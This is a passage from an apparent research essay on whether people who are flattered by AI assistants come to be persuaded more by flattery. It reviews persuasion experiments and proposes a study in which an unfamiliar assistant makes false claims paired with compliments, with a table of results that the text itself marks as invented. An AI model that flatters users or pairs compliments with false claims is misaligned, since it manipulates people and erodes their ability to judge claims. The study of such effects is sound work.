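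Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment fits this only in part. Nobody told participants what kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers persuaded 50%. But about half of the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and that belief made no detectable difference to whether they were persuaded. Tomaino's test is stronger because his participants did not choose what to believe about their adviser, whereas these participants did.

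The high starting point may reflect people's response to the AI's arguments more than trust carried over from the AI systems they already use. If it came mainly from carried-over trust, a bare answer from an AI should work nearly as well as a conversation. In the third experiment, half of the students got only a one-line message from "The LLM Assistant" that stated an answer without reasons. In their first disagreement with it, about 30% of those who would later see the correct answer accepted the message, compared with 61% to 74% of those who had a conversation.

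### Flattery from a stranger

None of these studies tested whether being flattered by one assistant makes people respond more to compliments from a new one. The study of one-line messages comes closest to showing that people can learn how much weight to give a cue. After four correct messages, 25% of students accepted a false one that contradicted an answer they felt sure of, compared with 6% after four wrong messages. The researchers had told these students whether the earlier messages were correct. Without that feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

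These students sensibly learned how much to trust unexplained answers from one source. A compliment about someone's intelligence can't turn out to be right or wrong about the puzzle. To learn to follow compliments, a person would have to connect them with how accurate the accompanying claims are, and then apply that lesson to compliments from someone new.

Workplace email could provide a test that doesn't involve AI. Suppose a personnel department sends staff a genuine link to a compulsory course and warns that they will lose access to their accounts unless they click today. Phishing emails, in which fraudsters pose as a trusted sender to steal passwords, use the same false urgency. If staff who had received many such genuine emails later clicked on more phishing links than colleagues who had received calmly worded ones, that would be strong evidence for the habit argument, because the fraudster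 would be a different source using the same cue. But if the phishing emails copied the company's logo, staff might be trusting the company instead of responding to urgency.

Habituation to computer security warnings is less relevant to the claim. Habituation means responding less to something because it keeps happening. Someone who sees a browser warning every day and never comes to harm may stop reading it. That would resemble the earlier worry that people will stop treating manipulation as a sign of danger once well-meaning systems use it too. Under the habit argument, however, people will respond more to a cue because following it has led to good results.

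Researchers could extend a study like Ibrahim and colleagues' by having people use an AI assistant for three weeks. The assistant would always be right, but it would persuade half of the people by flattery and half by explanation. A second assistant, with a different name and voice, would then make a false claim to everyone, adding compliments for half of each group. The table shows invented results that would distinguish a habit of responding to flattery from a general trust in assistants.

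| Who the unfamiliar assistant misleads | If people learned to respond to flattery | If people learned to trust assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Flattered people, when it flatters them | 45% | 45% |
| Flattered people, when it doesn't | 30% | 45% |
| Informed people, whether or not it flatters them | 30% | 30% |

Researchers would need about 306 people in each of the four groups, or just over 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern in the middle column. The three-week study had more participants than that. If three weeks of flattery raised the share of people misled by only 5 percentage points instead of 15, researchers would need nearly 11,000.
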